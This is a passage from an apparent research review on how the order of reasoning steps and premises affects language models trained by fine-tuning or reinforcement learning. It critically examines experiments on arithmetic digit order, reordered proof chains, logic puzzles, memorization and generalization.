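Toy models may behave differently from real ones. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that DataAlchemy's models are far too small to reason and that its problems require only computation, since the model follows a set procedure. Reasoning models work in ordinary language, where they can consider several approaches and change direction. He also objects that Zhao and colleagues never compare the models with people, who also struggle outside their own field.

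The comparison with people matters little for overfitting to order, which is judged by comparing models trained in different ways. The point about fixed procedures matters more, because every DataAlchemy question and every problem in Lin and colleagues' experiments has one prescribed sequence of steps, so neither set of problems can show what a model does when it can choose the order.

Zhao and colleagues reply to the objection about size by reporting the same pattern in models they trained with up to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter strings. Both scored 100% on the form they had trained on, but they scored 8.5% and 0.01% on an unseen pairing of familiar operations. After training on two operations, neither model could handle problems with one, and they scored 0% and 0.26% on problems with three.

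This shows that pretraining doesn't prevent rigid behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about how the same models reason before fine-tuning, because Zhao and colleagues give no scores for that stage. The fine-tuning was also heavy, with 24,000 updates on 128 examples each. That is about 3 million examples, several times the number of possible strings.

Not all pretrained models behave this way either. The Qwen3-4B model that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned handled much longer chains of string operations than it had trained on. The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is unclear why their results differ. The variety of the training data is one plausible explanation, because DataAlchemy's models were often trained on only a single pairing of operations.

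Lin and colleagues' results partly carried over to several released models from 2024, which they told to answer three-step problems without writing any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. When they worded the problems as questions about apples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% to 35% with the premises in solving order, and from 91% to 5% with them in reverse. Subtracted variables therefore lowered accuracy in much larger models too, but premise order could make a bigger difference than it had in the small model trained from scratch.

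Pretraining also improved their own small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained further on the shuffled problems, scored 61% on random-order problems where all four possible steps subtracted a variable, compared with 2% for the GPT-2 trained from scratch.

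## Models trained on the same steps in different orders

A model can only overfit to an order it has learned, and some orders are much harder to learn than others. To measure this difficulty, researchers train several models on the same questions and reasoning steps, but put the steps in a different order for each model. They then test each model on new questions of the form it trained on. Because the test is in-distribution, a low score shows that the order was hard to learn and isn't evidence of overfitting.

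If the question determines every step, the minimum loss is zero for any canonical order, including invalid ones, so the loss alone is no reason to expect a difference. A perfect model could write the apples chain backwards, starting with "Dia has 20". But it would have to work out everyone's number before writing its first step, whereas in a valid step order each step takes one operation.

### The digits of an answer

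The simplest case has no reasoning chain, only the digits of a sum. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits. One version learned to write the answer in the usual order, as in 128 + 367 = 495, and another learned to write it backwards, as 594. Accuracy levelled off just above 85% in the usual format, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, the model went from failing to near-perfect somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

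The reason is that carrying lets the last digit of a number change the first digit of the answer. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000. Lee and colleagues proved that any procedure that writes the most significant digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start. Starting with the units requires only two digits and a carry at each position.

That proof describes the worst case. *Number Cookbook* (2024) points out that the next column to the right usually determines whether there is a carry. There is always a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, and never if they add up to 8 or less. Looking further right is necessary only when they add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. The usual order is therefore harder, but rarely much harder, which is more consistent with a plateau at 85% than with total failure.

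The usual order may also encourage guessing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the leading digit of a sum gives a clue about the next one. For example, when two single digits add up to 10 or more, the total is nine times as likely to be 10 as 18, so a model that has just written the 1 can improve its guess about the next digit without doing the addition.

The order that is easiest for a new network isn't always the easiest for a pretrained one. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reversed digits could lower the accuracy of models that had already learned ordinary arithmetic. The order in which people calculate doesn't reliably predict what is easiest for a model either. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learning addition got the most significant digit right first and then the lower digits in turn, the opposite of the order in which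 people add.

### Choosing an order by mutual information

Reversing the digits suits addition because of how carrying works, but other calculations may need a different order. In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained small models on six arithmetic tasks and tried every possible order of the answer's digits. Of the 24 possible orders for a four-digit answer, the usual one ranked 18th for three-digit addition and 20th for two-digit multiplication. The best order for multiplication was tens, hundreds, units, thousands.

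Since trying every order is expensive, Yang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing one in advance. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(S; t) = Σ P(*s*, *t*) · log [P(*s*, *t*) / (P(*s*) · P(*t*))]

Here *s* ranges over the questions and *t* over the values of one answer digit. The digit with the highest score goes first and becomes part of the question, and the rule then rescores the remaining digits.

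| Task | Usual order | Reversed | Chosen by the rule | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 85.1% | 99.99% | 97.5% | 99.99% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 70.2% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Chickens and rabbits from heads and legs | 34.9% | 45.0% | 89.5% | 92.1% |
| Average of all six tasks | 74.8% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 97.3% |

Mutual information is the entropy of the digit minus the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. In exact arithmetic, the question determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains and the score equals the digit's entropy. The rule therefore sorts the digits from most to least varied. In three-digit addition, the last three digits of the answer are equally varied, because each takes all ten values equally often. The rule cannot rank them, which probably explains why it missed the best order. It does not account for which digits depend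 on which, and it works when the most varied digits also happen to be the easiest to calculate.

The advantage was much smaller in a pretrained model. After fine-tuning on five of the tasks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 92.2% with the usual order, 95.0% with reversed digits and 96.0% with the rule. The rule's one-point lead over reversed digits is weak evidence that it works better, because on two of the tasks the rule chose the reversed order and the two scores still differed by about 0.6 points. When Yang and colleagues applied the rule to labels for English texts, such as "insult" and "obscene", it raised average accuracy by about one point.

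### Multiplication and proofs, forwards and backwards

An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, reordered whole steps. In their main task, a model multiplies two four-digit numbers and shows its work. For 2198 × 1589, the chain first splits each number into thousands, hundreds, tens and units. It then multiplies everything out into 16 products and adds them in rounds until only 3,336,900 + 155,722 is left. The answer is 3,492,622. A program wrote these chains in three orders:

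- **Sequential:** the steps from the split to the last sum, then the answer.
- **Reversed:** the steps from the last sum back to the split, then the answer.
- **Answer first:** the answer, then the reversed steps.

An and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-2-7B on each order, with a million problems available for training. They also trained Gemma-2B from random weights on each order. The sequential models learned the task far faster than the others. The reversed models got a few complete solutions right, all in the second half of training, and the answer-first models got 0% of the final answers right. The ranking was the same for the models trained from random weights, so pretraining alone can't explain it, although they ran those experiments only once.

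The reversed models had a step before the answer, but it hardly helped. Their first step was 3,336,900 + 155,722, and finding those two numbers takes almost as much work as finding the answer.

An and colleagues suggest two causes for the effect of order. One is that a model can't use text it hasn't generated yet, so steps placed after the answer can't help it work out the answer. The score of 0% is consistent with this, but it mainly shows that these models couldn't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps first. An and colleagues didn't train a model on answers alone for comparison, so their results don't show whether the later steps made any difference.

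The other proposed cause is that a model learns false dependencies early in training and then has to unlearn them. The split is easy and depends only on the question, but it comes last in the answer-first chains. The fine-tuned sequential models could do it almost perfectly after 2,500 updates (about 10,000 examples), while the answer-first models took much longer. An and colleagues conclude that the answer-first models at first predicted the split from the answer and the other steps.

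A model could do that by copying digits from the line just before the split, which contains all the same ones. Copying always works in training, where that line is correct, but fails in a test if the model wrote the line itself and got it wrong. The paper describes the test inconsistently, with the model receiving the other steps in one description and having to write them in the other. If it received correct steps, copying would have worked, and the slow learning would need another explanation.

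Training on a bad order also had a lasting effect. An and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on reversed chains for 50,000 updates and then switched to sequential ones. The model learned the sequential order much more slowly than a copy that had never seen the reversed chains. This fits the idea of false dependencies, although long training on any other format might also have slowed the switch.

Neither cause explains another of their results. When they gave the models the question and all the correct steps, leaving only the answer to write, the sequential models still did better than the reversed ones. For pretrained Gemma-2B, this was true even when the training loss covered only the answer. All the steps came before the answer, so the model did not need to look ahead. It also was not trained to predict the steps, so it could not have learned false dependencies among them that way. Distance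 may be the reason, since the last sum comes just before the answer in a sequential chain, but seven long lines separate them in a reversed one. Wang and colleagues recommended keeping the tokens that a step needs close to it, and this result suggests that some valid step orders may be easier to learn than others.

The second task was proving statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They alternated between tactics, which are the proof steps, and states, which list what remains to be proved. An and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 statements with proofs of three to five tactics, in either the original or the reversed order, and tested it on 1,000 other statements.

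The paper gives two figures for how much better the original order did. It did 20 points better on tactic prediction, which only requires the model's tactics to prove the theorem. The abstract gives 11 points for "proof success rate", which isn't the name of either measure used for this task. That is presumably the other measure, proof generation, which also requires the model to write every intermediate state correctly.

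An and colleagues think that the order in a textbook is not always the best one. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might rewrite it as (x + 2)² + 1 and then say that squares are never negative. An and colleagues would put the fact about squares first, because it explains why anyone would rewrite the expression. They estimate that 17.3% of the 57 nontrivial proofs in two chapters of a graduate textbook introduce the key idea too late, although the nine examples they list would be 15.8%. They never trained a model on rearranged textbook proofs, so the benefit of rearranging them is a guess. Stating a general fact early doesn't break any dependency, so this too is partly a choice among valid orders.

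### One calculation in eight orders

In *C²DLM*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2025) tested more orders on a 13-step calculation. Each question gives the values of two invented variables, Zorin and Vortex, and asks for a third, Stardust. The chain calculates the variables in between, starting with Quasar = (Zorin + Vortex) × 0.5 + 10. The questions don't include the formulas, so a model has to learn them from the training chains.

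They generated 2,000 training problems, wrote the chain for each in eight orders, and tested four models on 500 new problems. Three were autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, like the other models discussed so far. The fourth, LLaDA-8B, was a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks, can fill them in any order, and attends in both directions.

| Order of steps in training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) |
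|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60.6% | 47.6% | 22.4% | 38.6% |
| Neighbouring steps swapped | 44.2% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 36.6% |
| Random order 1 | 23.0% | 4.0% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Random order 2 | 32.4% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| Random order 3 | 33.2% | 29.8% | 24.2% | 40.6% |
| Depth-first | 2.4% | 18.2% | 20.6% | 38.2% |
| Fully reversed | 0.2% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 41.8% |
| Final step moved to the front | 0.2% | 14.0% | 31.4% | 42.4% |
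| No chain | 36.4% | 44.6% | 15.6% | 57.6% |

Both 8-billion-parameter autoregressive models were most accurate when trained on the valid order, but the accuracy they lost with other orders depended little on how far the steps had moved. Moving the final step to the front leaves the other 12 steps in sequence, so the Kendall tau with the valid order is still 0.69. Yet this change reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy to almost zero, while random orders, which have an average tau of 0, left it at 23% to 33%.

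Broken dependencies explain the results better. Judging by the formulas in Han and colleagues' printed example, swapping the first step with the second, the third with the fourth and so on breaks only one dependency, because the steps in every other pair can come in either order. This change affected both models least. Moving the final step to the front forces the model to predict the result before calculating anything.

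That change also provides the comparison missing from An and colleagues' experiments. A model trained without chains also has to guess the result immediately, but it did much better, with 36.4% against 0.2% for Qwen3-8B and 44.6% against 14.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. For these two models, training with steps after the result was worse than training with no steps, possibly because the result makes up only a small part of the loss when the chain is long. The chains also appear to end by restating the answer, which in principle lets a model correct its first guess, but copying the first line was enough in training because that line was always right.

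Llama-3.2-1B doesn't fit this account. It did slightly better on average with the invalid orders, and best with the final step first. With 500 test problems, differences of three or four points could easily be chance, but a nine-point difference is less likely to be. Han and colleagues used only one random seed, and the model did poorly in every condition.

The diffusion model scored between 34% and 42% whatever the order, which supports the idea that left-to-right prediction causes much of the sensitivity to order. However, it scored 57.6% with no chain, so the steps didn't help it in any order. Han and colleagues' method trains the model to attend to the steps that each step depends on. It raised accuracy on the valid order from 38.6% to 50.6%, still below what the ordinary diffusion model scored without a chain. Answering directly may be unusually easy here because every problem uses the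 same formulas and there are only about 10,000 possible pairs of inputs.

### Varying the order without breaking dependencies

Chain augmentation can't safely rely on shuffling the steps at random, because this will almost always produce an invalid order if the problem has much structure. By the formulas in Han and colleagues' example, the 13 steps have 1,056 valid orders out of about 6.2 billion, so a random shuffle has roughly a one in 5.9 million chance of being valid. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), shuffling the steps eliminated the benefit of training on long solutions. Anyone who wants varied chains therefore has to generate them from the dependency graph, or at least check them against it.

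These results are not evidence that training on several valid orders helps. An and colleagues compared one valid order with invalid ones. Han and colleagues did the same and didn't test the other 1,055 valid orders. Training on all 1,056 equally often would add about 10 bits of unavoidable loss per chain, and some of those orders would put a result far from the step that uses it.

Query augmentation doesn't carry the same risk, because the chain can keep a valid step order however the question is shuffled.

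## Fine-tuned pretrained models tested on reordered and reworded problems

Several research groups have fine-tuned pretrained models on problems of one known form and tested them on another. Few also tested the models on the altered problems before fine-tuning, so the before-and-after comparison is often incomplete.

### Logic problems of at most three steps

Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There’s No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, used problems so simple that no test question could have a fundamentally new structure. Each one lists some premises and asks whether a hypothesis follows from them. For example:

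- Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere.
- Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid.
- Alice is not timid.

Proving the hypothesis that Alice is sincere takes two steps. She isn't timid, so she must be judgmental, and therefore sincere. The hardest problems take three steps, and in the easiest the hypothesis is itself one of the premises.

The researchers fine-tuned eight models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 such problems, with up to 50 premises each. The models learned to answer "yes" or "no" without writing reasoning chains, so the results concern the order of premises rather than the order of reasoning steps.

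All eight models scored at least 94% on new problems from the same generator, even on three-step problems. Ariyani and colleagues also tested the models on two test sets from other generators, called Rule Priority (RP) and Label Priority (LP). On three-step LP problems, scores ranged from 68.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 98.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two differences between the test sets stood out. In RP and LP, plain facts such as "Alice is timid" always come after the either-or premises, while in the training set they are mixed in. LP also repeats some premises. Ariyani and colleagues tested the effects of position, repetition and wording on Llama-3.1-8B. These are its average scores over problems of zero to three steps:

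| Change to the test problems | Same generator as training | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Plain facts last | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| All premises shuffled | 98.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Plain facts first | 97.7% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Ten repeated premises added | 98.0% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| New names | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| New adjectives | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
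| "If … then" in place of "or" | 88.8% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

Shuffling lowered the score by less than a point on problems from the training generator and by about five points on the other two sets. Putting the facts first lowered it by nearly ten points on RP and LP. The paper also mentions a 14-point drop on RP, but that is for one particular number of steps. The effects of position and repetition are not additive. With ten repeated premises, the model scored between 93.2% and 94.9% on LP wherever the facts were.

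Rewording lowered accuracy the most. "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" means the same as "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful", but the model had trained only on the first form. Its accuracy on three-step LP problems fell from 98.0% to 60.8%, where guessing would score 50%. It still answered nearly every zero-step problem correctly, because those only require finding a plain fact, whose wording hadn't changed.

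### Whether the training order explains the losses

Ariyani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models rely on shortcuts. The rewording result fits that conclusion well, but the order results are harder to interpret because the premises in the training set had no canonical order and appeared in whatever order the generator drew them.

The generator discarded any premise that contradicted the earlier ones, and a plain fact is more likely to do so than an either-or statement. This should have left slightly more facts near the start of the list, although the later selection of problems by number of steps could have changed that. Facts at the end should therefore have been least familiar to a model that simply preferred the training order, but Llama-3.1-8B did best with them there. Shuffling the RP problems lowered accuracy by five points, even though it mixed the facts in among the other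 premises, as in training. Facts at the end may be easier for a model that has to answer immediately.

The position of the facts also doesn't explain why some of the other models did badly on RP and LP. Llama-3.1-8B had no trouble with facts at the end, but it was one of the two models that did best on those test sets. The same tests on Llama-3.2-3B might have been more informative.

Ariyani and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 problems with the facts in varied positions. Differences between positions became smaller, so the choice of training data affects this sensitivity, though the original training may not have caused it. The new model did worse than the old one on three-step LP problems. Training on problems with repeated premises also made repetition less harmful, but repetition still lowered accuracy on LP.

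Results are missing for the eight models on these problems before fine-tuning. Ariyani and colleagues tested three other models without fine-tuning them, but only on the standard versions of the test sets. GPT-4o scored 51.2% on three-step LP problems when it answered directly, which is about chance. If the small models were also guessing before fine-tuning, even a full comparison would provide little evidence about the effect of order.

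OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored at least 98% on every test set and number of steps. When it was told to explain its reasoning, the few mistakes it still made could be due to how it interpreted words, such as treating "podgy" and "overweight" as synonyms. Ariyani and colleagues suggest that reasoning chains might also make fine-tuned models more robust, especially when combined with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. However, they note that a chain can't easily prove that a hypothesis doesn't follow.

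He and colleagues tested their models before and after fine-tuning. After training on answers alone, their two Llama models lost 1 to 2 points when the premises were shuffled, which was about the same as or less than they lost before fine-tuning. The drop is far smaller than the 34-point gap that Yao and colleagues found after training only on solving order.

### Altering the training puzzles themselves

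A model can also do well on its training problems by remembering their answers. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver works out who is who from what each person says. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each group size from two to eight people, either with reasoning chains or with answers alone.

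They then altered the training puzzles. Some changes replaced all or part of a person's statement, which changed the solution. Others reordered the statements or changed the names. For each kind of change, they calculated

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

A model that solves every original puzzle and half of the altered ones scores 0.5. On the eight-person training puzzles, scores were around 0.5 under various changes.

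The models generally had more trouble with changes to a puzzle's logic than with changes to its language, such as reordering. This would be expected if they partly remembered the answers, because a remembered answer is still correct after reordering but not after a statement is replaced. An exception was the language change that made knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy on those puzzles was close to zero, perhaps because the models still assumed that knights are honest.

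With longer training, the models developed a more general ability to solve puzzles even as they memorized more. As Llama3-8B trained on answers alone, it memorized more puzzles, but of the puzzles it solved, it failed a smaller share once they were altered. Fine-tuning on one group size also generally improved accuracy on others.

The comparison with untuned models is again incomplete. Xie and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models on ordinary puzzles of different sizes, and tracked how the effect of alterations changed during training. But untuned models could rarely solve the largest puzzles, so their memorization scores on those puzzles would be of little use.

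### New numbers in the same order

How much accuracy does a model lose if both the order and the wording stay the same? Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested this by changing only the numbers in math problems. Their models wrote Python programs in place of ordinary reasoning chains, and a computer ran the programs. For the apples problem, a program could be:

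ana = 6
ben = ana + 2
cem = 2 * ana
dia = ben + cem

If Ana has 9 apples instead of 6, only the first line needs to change. The computer does the arithmetic, so a wrong answer usually means the model wrote the wrong program.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on programs for GSM8K problems in two ways. Concrete supervision paired the original problem with its program. Masked supervision replaced the names and numbers with typed variables such as `alice_books:int`. They tested both the fine-tuned and untuned models on 1,121 original problems and 6,701 versions with new numbers.

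| Model | Fine-tuning | Original numbers | New numbers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 83.6% | 69.2% | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Concrete | 88.2% | 74.6% | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | 88.2% | 74.6% | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 58.2% | 49.6% | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Concrete | 61.0% | 53.7% | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | 60.9% | 53.7% | 7.2 |

Fine-tuning doesn't explain Llama's gap of almost 14 points, because the untuned rows show that the gap was slightly larger before fine-tuning. Hiding the numbers during training also made almost no difference, which is further evidence that the models hadn't overfitted to the numbers in the training set.

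Much of the gap arose because the models often failed to round their answers. For example, 40 books fill 5 boxes of 8. With 42 books, the division gives 5.25, but the correct answer is 6 boxes. Changing the numbers in a problem creates many cases like this. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the answers automatically, fine-tuned Llama's accuracy on the new numbers rose by about 8.5 points. If rounding makes no difference to the original problems, this leaves a gap of about 5 points after fine-tuning and 7.6 before. About 8% of the altered GSM8K problems also had wrong reference answers, though Zhou and colleagues report that removing these made only a modest difference.

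Fine-tuning did change the pattern of errors. With automatic rounding, the number of problems that Llama solved with the original numbers but missed in at least one new version fell from 431 to 212 or 213, depending on the supervision. The number it got wrong in every version rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues emphasize this increase and say that the models learned to fail consistently, but the decrease is an improvement and affected many more problems.

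Zhou and colleagues found no systematic gain in consistency when the models wrote ordinary reasoning chains or solved harder problems from the MATH benchmark. The higher GSM8K accuracy may also be partly due to how the models generated their programs. The table shows results from always choosing the most probable token. With random sampling, untuned Llama averaged 88.9% on the original numbers and 75.7% on the new ones over five attempts, slightly better than either fine-tuned version.

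Given these results, a test that changes the numbers as well as the order could show a sizeable drop in performance even if the new order had no effect, so the cleanest comparison keeps every number the same.

### What ten examples can teach

Fine-tuning can change the form of a model's solutions with very little data. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, on a separate set of ten step-by-step solutions for each benchmark, going through each set 20 times. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 64.0%, close to the 66.7% of the best published results in their comparison.

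They then repeated the experiment with ten damaged examples:

| Training examples | Average of five benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% | 84.2% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% | 88.2% |
| Solutions with shuffled steps | 52.4% | 83.6% |
| Solutions with garbled text | 51.6% | 80.1% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% | 67.6% |
| Answers only | 8.3% | 2.6% |

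Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so it must already have been able to solve many of these problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught it to use the expected format, a solution written out step by step. Training on answers alone taught it to skip the steps, and its accuracy fell sharply.

Wrong answers probably did so little harm because the final answer is only a few tokens at the end of a long solution, so it makes up a small part of the training loss.

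The model responded to what the steps said as well as to their layout. Shuffled steps, garbled text and mismatched solutions all produced much lower averages than correct solutions. Mismatched solutions produced the lowest average of the three, even though they kept a tidy step-by-step layout.

The effect of shuffled steps also varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, shuffled solutions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points compared with correct ones. On College Math, a set of university-level problems, correct solutions raised accuracy from 21.6% to 47.9%, but shuffled ones raised it only to 21.8%. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on damaged chains for their puzzles, shuffling the steps also slowed learning and lowered accuracy on new puzzles more than replacing one step with a wrong one. Like the experiments in the previous section, both studies compared a valid order only with invalid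 ones.

The source of the solutions also affected accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.3% over six benchmarks after fine-tuning on correct solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions. It averaged 31.2% after fine-tuning on correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes very long chains, which was below the 34.5% it scored before fine-tuning. This fits the suggestion in *Shape of Thought* that models learn more easily from text similar to what they would generate.

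More examples of the same kind didn't help. On four benchmarks, the model averaged 65.3% with ten examples from each training subset and 64.2% with 2,500. The large gains were mostly limited to the smaller Qwen models. Ten examples raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's six-benchmark average only from 9.9% to 10.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 15.0% to 16.7%. The conclusion that fine-tuning mainly copies form therefore applies best to models that can already solve the problems but don't reliably write out their solutions.

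Yang and colleagues tested the models on the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so the gains can reasonably be attributed to the ten examples. But they damaged only the training examples and never reordered or reworded the test problems. A model that learns a way of writing solutions from ten examples might learn a canonical step order just as quickly. Testing this would require fine-tuning a model on ten solutions in one valid order, then checking whether it can still solve problems that require a different order.

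## Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

The failures described so far could arise because SFT trains a model to imitate given answers or because the training examples are often too much alike. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning is one way to separate these causes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains for each training question. Training then makes chains with correct final answers more likely and chains with wrong ones less likely. There is no reference chain, so nothing prescribes the order of the steps.

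For the apples problem, reinforcement learning gives the same reward to a chain that starts with Ben and one that starts with Cem, whereas SFT on a canonical order pushes a model towards starting with Ben. But if every training question lists its premises in solving order, a model can earn full reward by using them in the order listed, so reinforcement learning doesn't penalize that rule any more than SFT does.

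So reinforcement learning might prevent overfitting to the order of steps but not to the order of premises. None of the comparisons below tests either kind of order separately. They mostly vary the rules, instructions, images, difficulty or subject matter.

### Cards and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), bases the claim in its title on experiments with two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It used compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. In both tasks, the prompt stated the rule that applied.

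The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images, some initial SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the new rules:

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
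| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores are for individual steps, not whole routes. Changing the images gave a similar pattern. After training on black suits, the model's score on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with more SFT.

The harm from more SFT is clearer than the benefit of reinforcement learning, which still left the model failing on 85% of the text card problems under the new rule. The benefit also depended on feedback from a checking program, which told the model what was wrong with an answer and let it try again. Reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rule by about 6 points with ten checks per problem, but by only about half a point with one check.

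Reinforcement learning could not replace SFT here either. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT on the text card game, every run failed because the model rambled and its answers were unusable. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) also found that a little SFT helps, even on corrupted examples. Its models reached 69.3% when reinforcement learning followed SFT on eight such examples, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone. But too much SFT could do lasting damage. When Chu and colleagues started from a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, they could not restore performance on the new card rule with reinforcement learning.

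These results are weak evidence about imitating reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning chains.

### Instructions that never changed

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor generalization of supervised fine-tuning to the training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The card game training set had 10,000 examples from Chu and colleagues' data. The Sokoban training set paired 3,981 positions with a correct move, which was always named up, down, left or right. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

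After SFT on answers alone, both models scored 0% when the test prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Scoring Qwen's answers to the same prompts by the old instructions raised its score to 93%, close to its 98% on ordinary puzzles. Qwen could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so ignoring them had never increased its loss, as with the operation names in DataAlchemy.

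Frozen instructions don't explain every failure. In the card game, Qwen scored 61% under the training rule and 23% when face cards counted as 5. It scored only 1% when the prompt gave a new rule but the scoring used the old one, so it had not simply kept using the old card values.

The remedy was to vary the instructions during training. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt, and the card examples used several values for the face cards. The researchers also tried training on reasoning chains, with and without varied instructions. The results for Qwen were as follows, with Sokoban scores averaged over three sets of new names and three kinds of harder puzzle:

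| Training | Sokoban: familiar | Sokoban: new names | Sokoban: harder | Cards: familiar | Cards: face cards worth 5 | Cards: larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% | 61% | 23% | 2% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 88% | 32% | 78% | 71% | 3% |
| Chains | 100% | 58% | 46% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Chains, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 57% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
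| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 27% | 93% | 80% | 69% |

Varying the instructions almost eliminated the problem with new names, but without reasoning chains it didn't help with harder puzzles. Varying one feature of the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will handle changes in others, so varied wording may help little when the premises are reordered.

Training on chains of thought helped most on harder problems. The harder Sokoban puzzles had a larger grid, a second box or both. On puzzles with both, Qwen scored 19% after training on answers, 28% after training on chains and 40% after training on chains with varied instructions. On the card task with five cards instead of four, the scores were 0%, 26% and 29%. Chains also helped with new card values, even when the training instructions never varied, perhaps because writing out the steps makes a model use the values in the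 prompt.

The results don't show which property of the chains mattered. The chains came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the SFT models learned indirectly from reinforcement learning. For each question, the researchers sampled 16 chains and kept the correct ones. Many questions could therefore have had several solutions in the training set, and this variety may have helped as much as the written steps did.

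The comparison with reinforcement learning is also less decisive than it looks in the table. Llama reached only 43% on familiar Sokoban puzzles with reinforcement learning, so the model had not learned the task well in that run. On five-card problems, Llama scored 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% with chains and varied instructions. The reported scores for every method come from the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, so they are probably all somewhat too high.

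### One chain per question or several

SFT often uses one chain per question, while reinforcement learning samples many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains the difference in how well the two methods generalize. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and 12 other tasks, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct chain per question did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

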